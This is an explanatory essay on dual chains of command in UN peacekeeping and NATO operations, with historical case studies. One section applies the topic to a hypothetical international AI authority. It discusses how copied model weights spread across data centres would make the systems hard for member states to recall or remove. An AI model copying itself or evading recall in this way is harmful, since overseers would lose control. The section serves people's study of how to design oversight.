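# Dual chains of command in UN and NATO forces, and whether AI systems could be given one

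## Why soldiers in international forces have two superiors, and why this is asked about AI

In a dual chain of command, a military unit answers to an international commander for operations and to its own government for everything the government has not handed over. UN peacekeeping missions and NATO operations work this way because neither organisation has its own army. States lend them troops but remain the soldiers' employers.

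When a country lends a battalion to a UN mission, a private in that battalion takes daily orders from officers of the same nationality, up to the battalion commander. Above the battalion, the chain of command is international. It runs through a sector commander, who may come from another country, to the force commander, who leads all the mission's troops, and then to the head of mission, usually a civilian appointed by the UN Secretary-General. The head of mission reports to UN headquarters in New York, and the Security Council sets the mission's mandate. In its policy on authority, command and control in peacekeeping, the United Nations (2019) calls the force commander's authority "UN operational command and control", which covers where the battalion goes and what it does there.

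The private's pay and promotions come from the home country. Its government handles these matters in the field through a national contingent commander, the senior officer of its troops in the mission. Punishment is mostly a national matter too. If the private assaults a civilian, the force commander must make sure it is reported, and the UN may make a preliminary investigation, or a full one if the home country does not open its own in time. But only the home country can impose a penalty. The United Nations' *How Peacekeeping Operations Work* (2025), a lesson for peacekeepers about to deploy, describes the same division. The state keeps control of pay, allowances, promotion and discipline, and the UN's remedy for misconduct is to send the soldier home.

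Two parties can therefore end the private's tour early. The UN can repatriate an individual, and the government can take back the whole battalion.

On paper, the 2019 policy keeps the two chains of command separate. Soldiers must not act on instructions from their own government about operations, and must tell their UN superiors at once if they receive any. This is a lot to expect of officers, because the same government decides their promotions.

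### Why the UN has no army of its own

The founders of the UN planned a firmer arrangement than this, and Levin (2024) traces the plan and its failure in *A Primer on Articles 43–47 of the U.N. Charter*. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had relied on individual states to carry out its sanctions, and the drafters of the Charter wanted the Security Council to have forces ready to use. Under Article 43, all members undertake to make armed forces available to the Council "on its call and in accordance with a special agreement or agreements". Each agreement would set the number, type, readiness and general location of the forces, and each state would ratify its agreement under its own constitution. A Military Staff Committee of the chiefs of staff of the Council's five permanent members would give strategic direction. The drafters postponed deciding who would command the troops.

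Even under this arrangement, the soldiers would have belonged to national contingents, not to a UN army in the ordinary sense. A government would have committed its troops once, in a ratified agreement, instead of deciding separately for each mission, as it does today. In return, Article 44 would have given a state without a seat on the Council the right to take part in decisions about using its own contingent.

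In 1946 the Council told the Military Staff Committee to work out the details. The committee reported in April 1947 that it had agreed on 25 of 41 proposed articles. The Soviet Union wanted the contributions to be equal in strength and composition because it thought unequal ones would favour its Western rivals. China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States wanted "comparable" contributions, with each state giving what suited its forces. The United States argued that strict equality would make it harder for the Council to draw on states with small militaries. The five states also disagreed about stationing the troops at overseas bases, which the Soviet Union feared would help to encircle it.

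Levin mentions a rival explanation from Jonathan Soffer, that states did not want to surrender control of their armed forces at all. The two explanations are compatible, but if the Cold War was the only obstacle, agreements should have become possible once it ended. In the 1990s, Russia and at least five other states supported reviving Article 43, and Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali put it forward as an option. The United States and the United Kingdom were hesitant, and the Council never opened negotiations. It had still concluded no agreements when it dropped the item from its list of pending matters in 1997, according to the United Nations' summary of Charter practice. This fits Soffer's explanation somewhat better, though the two governments could have hesitated for other reasons.

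The UN therefore borrows troops from member states, and has negotiated for them mission by mission since the General Assembly authorised the first peacekeeping operation in 1956, during the Suez Crisis. For the large enforcement actions in Korea, Kuwait and Libya, the Security Council instead authorised coalitions, and the states in them kept command. By Levin's count, eleven peacekeeping missions were active in July 2024, and none of the seven largest contributors of troops and police had a seat on the Council.

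Nobody designed the resulting trade-off, in which contributing states have less say over the use of their troops than Article 44 would have given them but can withdraw them more easily. A government that dislikes how a mission is using its battalion cannot vote on the matter, but no standing agreement required it to send the battalion.

### NATO forces are on loan too

NATO also depends on its members for most of its troops, although it is a military alliance with permanent headquarters and a permanent top commander for operations. NATO's *Military organisation and structures* describes forces that member countries place at the alliance's disposal, under rules for the transfer of authority that vary from country to country. According to NATO, its operations command consists of standing headquarters to which members add national forces for particular roles and tasks. The members decide by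 consensus. In *NATO at War*, the opening chapter of a book on the alliance in Afghanistan, Auerswald and Saideman point out that a reluctant member can stay out of an operation, or contribute only what it likes and attach conditions to whatever it sends.

### The words for what governments keep

A state that lends military units to an international force is called a troop-contributing country, and all the troops it lends make up its contingent. The state's complete authority over its own forces is called full command. It covers everything, including battle orders, equipment and leave. Governments do not hand it over, so no UN or NATO commander has full command of another country's soldiers.

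The international commander has narrower authority, usually called operational control, to assign tasks to lent units for a stated mission, place or time. The United Nations (2008) used this term in its earlier command policy and defined it as authority over tasks "usually limited by function, time, or location". The current UN term is "UN operational command and control". Civilian secondment is similar. The host office assigns the employee's daily work, while the home office pays the salary and can end the secondment.

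Governments also restrict how their troops may be used while on loan, and these restrictions are called caveats. The most common type is geographical and keeps a unit within its sector. Auerswald and Saideman also found contingents that could only defend themselves, that could not operate at night or in snow, that could not work alongside certain other participants, and that their governments would not let a commander split into smaller units. In the coalition that occupied Iraq after 2003, the Thai battalion's rules barred it from leaving its camp. Undeclared caveats are worse than declared ones, because a commander cannot plan around them and may only learn of them when giving an order. Challenges Forum's *Mission Leadership, Coordination and Integration*, a guide for the heads of peace operations, treats bargaining over undeclared caveats during a crisis as a critical question for mission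 leaders, and uses the joint UN and African Union mission in Darfur as its example.

Caveats cover situations that a government has anticipated. For other situations, a designated national officer, usually the most senior one in the contingent, holds a "red card". This is the power to tell the international commander that the contingent will not take part in an operation, for example because the officer thinks the order is illegal, reckless or against the country's interests. The British general Mike Jackson played a red card in 1999, when his American superior in NATO wanted British troops to block the runways of Pristina airport in Kosovo against Russian reinforcements.

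Governments can also hold back their forces more quietly. During the same war, the United States sent Apache attack helicopters to Albania but never authorised their use in combat, although NATO commanders badly wanted to use them against Serb ground forces.

Unlike all of these, withdrawal removes the contingent from the force. Under the UN's 2019 policy, a government that wants its contingent back before the agreed period ends must give "adequate prior notification".

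### The question about AI

Suppose a group of states set up an international AI authority to run or control advanced AI systems. No such authority exists, but its founders might want it, for example, to do dangerous research under common supervision or to enforce a treaty that limits what others may build. Suppose also that its AI systems obeyed only the authority's leadership. AI researchers would call the leadership the systems' only principal, meaning the only person or body on whose behalf they act and whose instructions they should follow. If the leaders began to abuse their position, by spying on member governments or refusing to leave office when their terms ended, what could the member states do about it?

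The soldiers in a UN force are part of the safeguard against its misuse. A force commander who wanted to use the mission for private ends would have to give the order to battalions from a dozen countries, whose officers have careers and families at home and answer to courts there. Any of them might refuse or contact their government, and any of the governments might withdraw its troops. The commander would then have to persuade another government to replace them.

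An AI system has no salary for a government to stop and no home country to return to. It is also technically hard to take back because it can be copied. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively small amount of software to run them. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and with more computing power can run many copies at once.

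The analogy between an AI system and a battalion breaks down in a few places. A state that had given money, chips or engineers to the training could not withdraw its share of the result, because no identifiable part of the weights would be its own. Deleting the weights in one data centre would leave any copy in another intact. And a leadership short of capacity could start more copies, if it had the hardware, without asking a government for more troops.

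Such an authority might still be stopped. Its computers would stand on some state's territory and use its electricity, so the host could cut the power or send in the police. It might also still need human engineers, who could walk out. An authority with no armed force might be badly placed to resist either. How reassuring this is depends on things that are hard to foresee, such as whether the leadership had spread copies over several countries, and whether its systems could defend themselves or their hardware. The underlying question is what the authority would have to keep obtaining from its members, and whether they could withhold it in time. An authority that runs on weights it already holds may need much less from its members than one that must keep borrowing soldiers.

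The states might try to restore the dependence by designing the systems to take their tasks from the authority while each member keeps some power to restrict or recall them, much as a government does with its contingent. Whether that could work depends first on what divided command has achieved among human soldiers.

### Limiting, stopping and removing

Divided command could have any of several effects on an authority, and evidence for one of them is easily mistaken for evidence of another.

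A state's power to withhold its troops could limit single acts. When a contingent declines an order, the operation continues under the same commander, who finds other troops or changes the plan. Caveats and red cards mostly work this way. The same power could also stop an operation, if the commander cannot do the job with what remains. Suppose ten states each send 1,000 soldiers. If one state leaves, the commander loses a tenth of the force, which may be tolerable. But if that state owned all the helicopters, its departure might be enough to end the operation.

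Removing an authority means ending its ability to act, against the wishes of those who run it, which is much harder than limiting what it does. In the imaginary force, removal would require that enough states leave to make the rest unable to go on, and that no others replace them, although the leadership would presumably do all it could to keep some and recruit others. Even then, the UN would still have its headquarters, its Secretary-General and its other missions. For an AI authority, removal would mean that the leadership could no longer run the systems anywhere, including copies that the member states did not know about. A general's refusal to block a runway shows that divided command can limit an act, but it is at best weak evidence that divided command could remove an authority whose leaders are determined to stay.

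Nothing limits these powers to cases of abuse, so a state can also use them wrongfully, to stop lawful operations. In 2006, when a crowd attacked a Norwegian team in northwestern Afghanistan, caveats kept nearby NATO troops from going to its aid. The problem would be worse for an AI authority with inspection duties, since the member with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to use its veto. If one state can halt the authority alone, wrongful stops will be easy. Requiring many states to agree makes wrongful stops rarer but also makes removal harder.

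## What the written rules transfer and what governments keep

How easily one state can halt an operation depends partly on which powers it gave up when it lent its troops. The UN and NATO both divide military command into several narrower powers, and a government gives some of these to the international commander and keeps the rest.

### Who may order what in a UN mission

In its 2019 policy, the United Nations calls the broadest power that states transfer "UN operational authority". This is the right to use a contingent's capabilities for the mission's tasks. The Secretary-General holds it under the Security Council and passes it to the head of mission. It covers only tasks within the Council's mandate, during the period the state agreed to and inside the mission area. For example, it does not allow a head of mission to send a battalion into a neighbouring country.

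The head of mission works through the force commander, whose "UN operational command and control" includes assigning tasks, setting objectives and directing whole units or parts of them. The force commander also draws up the mission's military chain of command, including who takes over when a commander is away. Below the force commander, sector and battalion commanders hold "UN tactical command and control", which lets them direct troops locally and in detail as they carry out tasks set by their superiors.

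The force commander has less freedom than this suggests. Before a major operation or redeployment, the head of mission, the chief of staff, the head of the police and the civilian director of mission support should confer, and the head of mission must agree. The force commander alone decides what attack helicopters and combat engineers do. But the director of mission support assigns work to transport helicopters, medical units and most logistics units, so a force commander who wants to fly soldiers somewhere needs the director to provide the aircraft.

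These checks are internal to the UN and would exist even if all the soldiers came from one country. The power to replace a bad leader is internal too. The Secretary-General can suspend or revoke the delegation under which a head of mission manages staff, money and property. The policy gives contributing governments a say only over their own troops, with no vote on who leads the mission or for how long.

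### The national officer beside the chain

Each contingent has its say through its national contingent commander. Under the 2019 policy, the United Nations leaves this officer "administrative control" of personnel, supply, services and other non-operational matters. The officer must not use this control in ways that harm operations. The force commander must keep a "coordination chain" to each contingent commander, separate from the chain of command. The force commander assigns tasks to units "in consultation with" the contingent commander, "as appropriate".

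It is unclear how much consultation this requires. The United Nations' 2008 policy added "(not meaning negotiation)" after the same phrase, making clear that the contingent commander could comment on a task but not bargain over it. The 2019 text omits those words. The omission probably doesn't give the contingent commander more of a say, because "as appropriate" seems to let the force commander decide whether to consult at all, but the contingent commander's government might argue otherwise.

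The UN treats a contingent commander's objection to how it is using the troops as a "military employment issue". Typical causes are a task national doctrine would not allow, a position the contingent thinks unsafe, or a conflict over the rules for using force. The contingent commander takes the matter to the force commander and then to the head of mission. If neither can settle it, the contingent commander may refer it to the home government, which may raise it with the Under-Secretary-General for Peace Operations in New York. The force commander can also send the dispute to New York through the head of mission.

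The procedure has no deadline, and nobody at the end of it has the power to decide. The policy also leaves open whether the contested order stands during the dispute. Presumably it does, since the soldiers are under UN command until someone changes the order, but an officer who wanted to wait could cite the omission as some justification.

### What changed between 2008 and 2019

The largest change concerns instructions from national governments. In 2008 the United Nations barred soldiers from acting on these only "if those instructions may result in actions contrary to UN policies" or harm the mandate. In practice, the officer who received an instruction would often have had to judge whether the ban applied. A battalion commander whose ministry told him to keep his patrols off the roads at night could have persuaded himself that the mandate would not suffer.

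The 2019 ban has no such exception, and the duty to report covers harmless instructions as well. If an instruction conflicts with UN orders, the mission passes the matter to headquarters in New York, which takes it up with the government "as required".

The UN also moved some decisions from its New York headquarters to the field. Under the 2008 definition of operational control, a force commander could give separate tasks to parts of a contingent with headquarters' approval. The commander also needed headquarters' approval to give a subordinate more than tactical control of a unit, and headquarters staff would brief the governments concerned. Neither requirement appears in the 2019 text, so governments lost one opportunity to hear about a change in command before it took effect.

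In 2008 the United Nations stated that contributing states keep "full and exclusive strategic level command and control" of their people and equipment. The 2019 policy has no equivalent sentence and uses "strategic" for the UN's own senior leadership. But it still defines the UN's authority as something states transfer for an agreed period, and it still provides for early withdrawal, so the change in wording does not mean that governments gave up their full command.

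The 2019 policy was due for review by October 2021, but the UN does not seem to have replaced it. The UN's *Lesson 1.6 How Peacekeeping Operations Work* (2025) still gives the 2019 policy as the governing text. The UN's *List of policy documents* for its police has an entry dated July 2021 whose summary matches the policy's opening paragraphs, so the UN may have reissued the text or simply posted it late.

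### NATO's five levels and the American rule

NATO's vocabulary is older and finer than the UN's, and the UN's 2008 definitions follow it closely.

| NATO level | What its holder may do | Nearest UN term |
|---|---|---|
| Full command | Give any order, on operations or administration; it exists only within a national force | None; states keep it |
| Operational command | Assign missions, deploy units, regroup forces, and delegate the lower levels | None in 2008; "UN operational command and control" (2019) comes close |
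| Operational control | Direct units for tasks usually limited by function, time or place, without using parts of a unit separately | "UN operational control" (2008), which did allow separate use of the parts |
| Tactical command | Assign tasks within a mission set by a higher commander | "UN tactical command" (2008), "UN tactical command and control" (2019) |
| Tactical control | Direct local movements in detail | "UN tactical control" (2008), part of "UN tactical command and control" (2019) |

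Under the rule on using parts of a unit separately, a NATO commander with operational control of a battalion may send it to hold a bridge, but may not send one of its companies to the bridge and another to an airfield under someone else unless the government agrees. Some of the contingents in Afghanistan that refused to be split into smaller units may therefore have been asking only for what the standard definition gave them. On paper, a UN force commander does have the power to split units, although UN missions have a reputation for looser command than NATO's.

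A state gives an international commander authority over its forces through a formal step called the transfer of authority. In NATO, the state specifies which forces it is handing over and at which level. The United Nations described the procedure for its own missions in 2008. The state and UN headquarters negotiate when and where the transfer will happen. It usually happens when the unit arrives in the mission area, but it can take place at the unit's home base. The government then confirms the transfer in an official message that gives the composition and strength of the units, and it must send another official message when it takes the authority back. Individual military observers need no message, because UN authority over them begins when they report for duty.

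The United States has its own rule, which sounds more restrictive. President Clinton's 1994 directive on peace operations, Presidential Decision Directive 25, reaffirmed that the President never relinquishes command of American forces. The President may, however, place them under a UN commander's operational control for a particular operation. That commander can give tasks to American units under their own officers, but cannot change the mission the President approved, send the troops outside the agreed area, break up their units, or promote or punish anyone. American officers also report separately to American headquarters. If they believe an order is illegal or outside the agreed mandate, and cannot settle the matter with the UN commander, they refer it home.

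Most of this follows from NATO's definitions, under which every member keeps full command, and operational control does not include discipline or the splitting of units. The procedure for doubtful orders resembles the UN's procedure for employment issues. The American position is unusual mainly because it is stated so openly. The relevant difference from the UN's position is that the United States reserves the right to end its participation at any time, while the UN asks for notice.

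### What ties the soldiers to home

If a battalion commander receives one order from the UN and a contrary one from the defence ministry, the definitions above determine which is valid, but they give the commander little reason to obey it. The stronger reasons to obey one order over the other come from the matters that governments keep under their own control.

Governments pay their own soldiers on UN missions, so the UN cannot dock a soldier's pay for refusing an order. The UN reimburses governments at a standard monthly rate for each soldier, and a government loses that money when its troops go home. For a poor country with several thousand soldiers abroad, this can be a serious sum. The reimbursement therefore gives the UN some influence over the government, through its finance ministry, but not over the officer in the field.

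National armies also keep control of promotion. A battalion commander usually spends six months or a year with the mission, then returns to an army whose generals decide on the next posting. Under the UN's 2019 policy, UN superiors appraise the officers who work in the mission's joint offices. A good report from a foreign civilian may help an officer's career, but the home army decides how much weight to give it.

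Discipline is the most one-sided of these ties, because only an officer's own government can court-martial him. An officer who defies a UN order for his own reasons can expect trouble at home, since the refusal embarrasses the government that lent him, but not if that government told him to defy it.

The same holds for crimes. Each contributing state signs a memorandum of understanding with the UN, which sets the administrative, logistical and financial terms for providing troops and the standards of conduct for those troops. Under the UN's model text, the contributing state has exclusive jurisdiction over crimes its soldiers commit while serving with the mission, so the host country's courts cannot try them. The UN has no criminal court of its own, but it can hold its own inquiry when someone dies or is seriously injured, and it specifies that national disciplinary powers do not prevent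 this.

Equipment also ties contingents to their governments. Contingents bring much of what they use, such as rifles, armoured vehicles and field hospitals. Their governments still own this equipment, and the UN reimburses them for its use. The UN obtains some specialised military assets, such as aircraft, through separate agreements with states, called letters of assist. A departing contingent can take all of this equipment with it.

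Pay, promotion and punishment influence whom an officer is afraid to disobey. Governments also own the equipment and are responsible for much of the supply, which affects what a force could do if its officers lost that fear. If a force commander were so popular that a battalion chose to stay after its government had recalled it, the soldiers would have no pay, would probably soon run short of spare parts and ammunition, and might face desertion charges when they returned. The commander could keep them for a while, but would have to find someone else to pay and supply them.

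### Leaving early

Governments can withdraw their troops by "formal communication" with headquarters, as a 2008 United Nations policy puts it. Neither that policy nor the 2019 one specifies how many days' notice of an early departure is "adequate" or sets a penalty for a government that gives too little.

The model memorandum of understanding does not fill the gap, because it leaves the two parties to settle the arrangements for termination in consultation. This is understandable, since the UN could hardly hold a battalion against the wishes of its government, and a strict notice period might discourage states from lending troops. A government also has reasons not to leave overnight. It needs time to bring out its people and vehicles, often with UN help, and it may want to lend troops again.

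Three months' notice of withdrawal would give an honest mission time to find replacements and limit the damage to its lawful work when a state leaves. It would also give an abusive leadership time to recruit more pliable contributors or finish whatever had alarmed the existing ones. As written, the rules make withdrawal easy for any single state but contain no procedure for several states to decide on it together.

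### An order to move a company

A made-up case shows how the rules fit together. A battalion of 800 soldiers, all from one country, guards a provincial capital. Armed men have begun raiding a town 100 kilometres to the north, and the mission expects another raid on Thursday. On Tuesday morning the force commander decides to send one of the battalion's companies, about 120 soldiers, to protect the town.

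The force commander first checks that the order is within the UN's authority. The town is in the mission area, the mandate includes protecting civilians, and the period the government agreed to has a year left. Because the move is a redeployment, the force commander discusses it with the chief of staff, the head of the police and the director of mission support, who has to find transport and arrange casualty evacuation. The head of mission agrees. The order then goes to the sector commander, then the battalion commander, then the company captain.

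The force commander has also consulted the national contingent commander, a colonel from the battalion's country. The colonel thinks the road is mined and the company is too small, so he telephones the defence ministry. He has broken no rule so far, because the UN forbids soldiers to act on national instructions but not to talk to their capitals.

Suppose the ministry shares the colonel's doubts and keeps to the rules. The colonel raises an employment issue with the force commander on Tuesday afternoon and with the head of mission that evening. On Wednesday he refers it to the ministry, whose ambassador asks to meet the Under-Secretary-General in New York. They may well reach a sensible compromise, such as a second company or a mine-clearing team. But if they don't reach it until Friday, and the battalion stays in its barracks until then, the raid will already have happened.

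The ministry might instead call the battalion commander and tell him not to move. He is now obliged to ignore the call and report it. If he reports it, the head of mission complains to UN headquarters, which takes the matter up with the ministry. But the battalion commander might keep quiet about the call and tell his sector commander that half his vehicles have broken down. The UN could send someone to inspect the vehicles and eventually send the battalion commander home, but the same ministry would choose his successor.

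Withdrawal would be out of proportion to a dispute over one company, and would not help by Thursday. But the government can use it as a threat on Tuesday. The head of mission knows that the government could take back all 800 soldiers, and may decide that keeping the provincial capital guarded matters more than winning this argument.

Under NATO command, the force commander might not have been free to split the battalion at all. If the government had agreed to that, the colonel could still have held a red card and refused on the spot. The UN's policies contain no such power. Its absence would help a UN commander facing a bluff, but an open refusal on Tuesday would leave two days to find another company, whereas a string of consultations and breakdowns might leave none.

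The town would be just as exposed if the ministry's objection were bad. The procedure does not require the government to show that the order is unlawful or reckless before it raises an issue, and the officials in New York who hear the complaint want to keep the contingent. A government that only wanted to avoid casualties before an election could follow the same steps just as quickly as one that had found a real abuse.

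### Instructions that nobody reports

The rule on national instructions relies on the officers who receive them to tell the mission, as when a ministry calls a battalion commander. The United Nations provides for periodic inspections to check compliance with the 2019 policy, but an inspector can examine a unit's vehicles more easily than its commander's telephone calls. If a mission has no reports of national instructions, there may have been none, or its officers may not have reported them.

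UN evaluators found in 2014 that contingents were taking direction from their capitals. The 2008 rule then in force banned only some such direction, so some of the officers may have thought they were within the rules. A later total ban removed this excuse, but governments kept control of salaries, promotions and courts martial. In deciding whether the UN or a state is responsible for a soldier's conduct, judges have likewise asked who had effective control rather than relying on the formal transfer of authority.

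## Orders refused or held up in the field

UN evaluators reported in 2014 that contingents were taking direction from their capitals, but the UN had complained about this long before. In Somalia in 1993, it publicly accused an Italian general of taking direction from Rome and tried to send him home.

### The Italian contingent in Somalia

The UN's second mission in Somalia took over from an American-led coalition in May 1993, with a mandate to disarm the country's militias, by force if necessary. A Turkish general, Çevik Bir, commanded its troops, and a retired American admiral, Jonathan Howe, headed the mission. According to a study of the use of force in UN operations by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the troop-contributing countries had not agreed beforehand on rules of engagement or command. Several contingents believed they could fight only in self-defence, and the Germans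 thought they should protect only their own camp. People later disputed whether Italy had agreed to more.

On 5 June militiamen killed 24 Pakistani peacekeepers in Mogadishu. The Security Council authorised the arrest of those responsible, and the mission began to hunt Mohamed Farah Aideed, the faction leader it blamed. On 2 July gunmen ambushed Italian troops during a search, killing three and wounding 30. Bir wanted to take the opportunity to punish Aideed's militia, but the Italians broke off the fight and left their post, Strong Point 42, minutes before UN air support could arrive. Their commander, General Bruno Loi, blamed an earlier sweep of his sector by American troops that nobody had told him about.

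A UN commission of inquiry, made up of a Zambian chief justice and generals from Ghana and Finland, later found that Italian officers had refused to follow Bir's orders in the hunt. When he told them to take a position by force, they negotiated with Aideed's militia to reach it, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *A Red-Faced United Nations Keeps Lid on Somalia Report*. The Italian government gave a more flattering account, saying its troops had talked to district elders and regained a post called Checkpoint Pasta, presumably the same position, without firing a shot (Clough, 1993, *Rome says commander will stay*).

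It is less clear who told Loi to refuse. The UN accused him of taking orders from Rome. Italy's defence minister, Fabio Fabbri, said Loi had "acted on his original instructions from Rome", and Loi himself said he had left Italy with a humanitarian mandate and had kept to it. If so, he was applying a restriction his government had set before he left. But Rome was also trying to influence current operations. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that after the ambush Fabbri demanded a larger role for Loi in deciding how to conduct them, and threatened to reconsider Italy's position if Loi did not get it.

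The quarrel became public after 12 July, when American helicopters fired missiles into a house where they expected to find Aideed and his clan's elders. The Red Cross counted at least 54 people killed, mainly civilians. Italy threatened to leave the mission. Two days later Kofi Annan, then the UN's head of peacekeeping, told reporters that Loi would go home and that his troops would move out of Mogadishu. Clough (1993) reported in *UN dismisses Italian general in Somalia* that Italy's foreign minister heard this from journalists.

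Fabbri answered with an "absolute refusal", and called the choice of commander a matter of Italian sovereignty. A UN spokesman told The Independent that whether the UN could fire the commander of a contingent was "under discussion". According to The Independent's *Italy makes peace*, the two sides calmed the row within days, and Italian newspapers reported that Loi would stay until his tour ended in September. The Secretary-General's spokesman confirmed to The Independent that units from a number of countries posed the same problem.

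In August the diplomats agreed on a compromise that would move about 800 Italian soldiers from the north of Mogadishu to the countryside. Loi presented this as the only way to show disagreement with UN policy, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Italy to Move Troops Out of Somali Capital* (1993). Some senior American officers were relieved, because they suspected Italy, Somalia's former colonial ruler, of favouring Aideed. But the Italian sector was one of the few peaceful parts of the city, and the UN had to find Bangladeshi, Malaysian or Indian troops to hold it.

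The hunt for Aideed went on without the Italians, who made up about a tenth of the force. The commission made two points that support Loi's objections. It thought the mandate too ambitious for the means and the will behind it, and it questioned whether the Security Council had ever envisaged the bombing of houses and meetings. However, the commission also treated the Italian refusal as a serious problem for the mission, and it is hard to see how Bir could have run any operation if each contingent had chosen its own part in it.

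### American units with their own commanders

In Mogadishu the United States also used its national chain of command to do more than the UN commander had ordered. All American soldiers in Somalia except logistics troops were under American command. A Quick Reaction Force answered to a general in the United States. The Rangers and commandos who arrived in August to catch Aideed answered to a different American headquarters, bypassing even the UN commander's American deputy.

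On 3 October the Rangers raided a hotel where Aideed's lieutenants were meeting. Bir and his deputy learned of the raid shortly before it started, and Howe only after it had begun. Somali fighters shot down two helicopters and trapped the Rangers. Malaysian and Pakistani troops and the Quick Reaction Force went to their rescue, but they had received no warning and had no chance to plan, and their radios did not work with the Rangers'. They took several hours to reach the Rangers. Eighteen Americans and one Malaysian died. Estimates of the Somalis killed and wounded range from 300 to 1,000.

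SIPRI concludes that American troops in Somalia used force in ways the UN had not authorised. The UN still bears some of the blame for the campaign, because its own staff recommended the 12 July attack and its New York headquarters approved it.

Four days after the raid, President Clinton announced that American troops would leave. In the commission's view, this left the UN "little choice" but to give up the hunt for Aideed. Italy had objected to the hunt since July and had threatened to leave, but had not stopped it. The UN could replace Italian infantry in a quiet sector, but its regular troops could not capture Aideed by force, and no other contributor was likely to supply the forces the Americans were withdrawing.

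### Two keys for air strikes in Bosnia

From 1993, NATO aircraft stood ready to defend UN peacekeepers in Bosnia and the towns that the Security Council had declared "safe areas". They could attack only if both the UN and NATO consented, an arrangement that became known as the "dual key". A NATO commander held one key and Secretary-General Boutros-Ghali held the other. In 1994 Boutros-Ghali allowed his civilian representative in the region, Yasushi Akashi, to approve air support for peacekeepers under fire. A battalion that wanted this support had to send its request up the UN's chain of command to Akashi.

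In March 1994 French peacekeepers near Bihać came under fire and asked for air support. Approval took hours, and when it came the aircraft no longer had a target. Serb pilots had also used an airfield at Udbina, in Serb-held Croatia, for attacks around Bihać, and NATO bombed it that November. The UN agreed to a strike on the runway but not on the planes parked beside it.

UN officials had reason for caution because their peacekeepers were lightly armed and scattered within easy reach of Bosnian Serb forces. When NATO bombed ammunition depots near Pale in May 1995, the Bosnian Serbs took several hundred peacekeepers hostage. France and Britain, which had thousands of soldiers on the ground, tended to share the UN's caution. The United States had no combat troops there and pressed for more bombing.

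The UN and NATO changed the arrangement in July 1995, after the fall of Srebrenica. Boutros-Ghali transferred the UN key from Akashi to the UN's military commander, General Bernard Janvier. Governments also agreed on which kinds of attack would bring a heavy response, and the UN pulled troops out of exposed positions. On 28 August a mortar attack killed dozens of people at a market in Sarajevo. Janvier was away, so his subordinate, the British general Rupert Smith, turned the UN key, and NATO began sustained bombing two days later.

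Two keys were still needed in August, but the UN's was now held by a soldier, who had a threshold agreed beforehand and fewer potential hostages to worry about. The delays of the previous two years therefore owed much to who had to consent and what that person stood to lose, not just to the need for two consents.

### The runway at Pristina

The American general Wesley Clark, who commanded NATO's war over Kosovo in 1999, answered to NATO's council as the alliance's commander and to Washington as commander of American forces in Europe (Auerswald, Saideman and Tierney, *How to Kill a Military Career*, 2006). On 12 June, as the war ended, Russian troops from the peacekeeping force in Bosnia moved to take Pristina's airport. Clark feared that Russia would claim a sector of Kosovo, and ordered the leading British troops to block the runways before Russian reinforcements could land.

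James Blunt, who led the foremost British unit, questioned the order because it went far beyond the mission he had expected. General Mike Jackson backed him and told Clark he would not start a third world war for him. *NATO at War* relies on Clark's memoir for the rest of the dispute. Clark appealed without success to Charles Guthrie, the chief of the British armed forces. Officers on the spot had therefore made the decision, and London supported it afterwards.

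Clark disagreed with Jackson but did not dispute his right to refuse. He wrote that everyone understood nations could override orders to their forces at any time.

The Russians held the airport for the time being, and nobody fired a shot. Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria had refused to let Russian aircraft cross their airspace, so the reinforcements that worried Clark did not fly in. Jackson's refusal to block the runway may have prevented a battle with Russia or only a tense standoff, depending on how the Russians would have responded. His decision would probably look much less wise today if the three governments had allowed the flights and Russia had gone on to occupy a sector of Kosovo.

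### Kosovo in 2004 and Meymaneh in 2006

Five years later NATO had more than 17,000 troops in Kosovo. Over two days in March 2004, ethnic Albanian crowds attacked Serbs, Roma and other minorities across the territory. Nineteen people died and about 4,000 had to leave their homes. Human Rights Watch investigated that summer and found that German soldiers in Prizren did not come to protect the town's Serbs and their churches, although UN police, some of them also German, repeatedly asked them to. Elsewhere a crowd burned the Serb village of Svinjare, within a few hundred metres of a French base.

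National restrictions explain part of this. Some contingents could not leave their sectors or take part in riot control, and German soldiers had no authority to use tear gas. They could have fired rifles into the crowd, but that might well have killed more people than the rioters did. Poor equipment and training also contributed, as did surprise, since the riots broke out in many places at once. Afterwards, NATO pressed its members to drop their restrictions in Kosovo, and Germany changed its law to let its soldiers use tear gas.

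The attack on the Norwegian team at Meymaneh in early 2006 is a clearer case of a caveat taking effect. The Norwegians ran a small reconstruction base, and the crowd that attacked them had more firepower. Most of the nearby troops who could not come were Germans, whose caveat confined them to their own area. NATO's headquarters in Afghanistan knew that it could not order them to help, so no officer had to refuse. The British, who were busy moving into Helmand in the far south, eventually sent a relief force. The judgement that it was "a near thing" comes from one unnamed American general, interviewed for *NATO at War* the following year.

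A red card might have done less harm at Meymaneh than the caveat did, because a German officer free to decide could have looked at the situation, heard the Norwegians on the radio and chosen to go. The caveat ruled this out because officials in Berlin had made the decision in advance, without knowing the circumstances. They had reasons for imposing it, and other governments imposed caveats too.

### The Cammaert inquiry into Juba

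In July 2016 government and opposition soldiers fought for three days in Juba, the capital of South Sudan, and the UN's headquarters there, UN House, was caught in the crossfire. Patrick Cammaert, a retired major general, led an independent inquiry into the UN mission's conduct. *Letter dated 1 November 2016 from the Secretary-General* (Ban, 2016) summarized its findings for the Security Council.

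More than 1,800 UN infantry were at UN House, in four contingents from China, Ethiopia, India and Nepal. Cammaert's team found that they "did not operate under a unified command". They received multiple and sometimes conflicting orders, and the mission underused the troops.

The conflicting orders that the team described came from the UN side, not from the soldiers' capitals. The force commander had put the commander of the Chinese battalion in charge of all the troops at UN House, in addition to his own battalion. He had also told the same officer to keep a command link to a sector headquarters across the city, which the fighting had physically cut off. The Chinese battalion abandoned some of its defensive positions at least twice.

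The worst failure was at Terrain camp, a private compound 1.2 kilometres from UN House. At about 3:30 p.m. on 11 July, government soldiers began forcing their way in. About 70 civilians were inside, and they alerted the mission at once. The soldiers went on to commit murder and rape. The mission's operations centre asked several times for a quick-reaction force, but every contingent declined, saying its troops were fully committed. The government's highest-ranking general provided an officer to see the force through a checkpoint, but no force came. South Sudanese security men brought most of the residents out by about 7 p.m. Three foreign aid workers stayed behind until a private security company fetched them the next morning.

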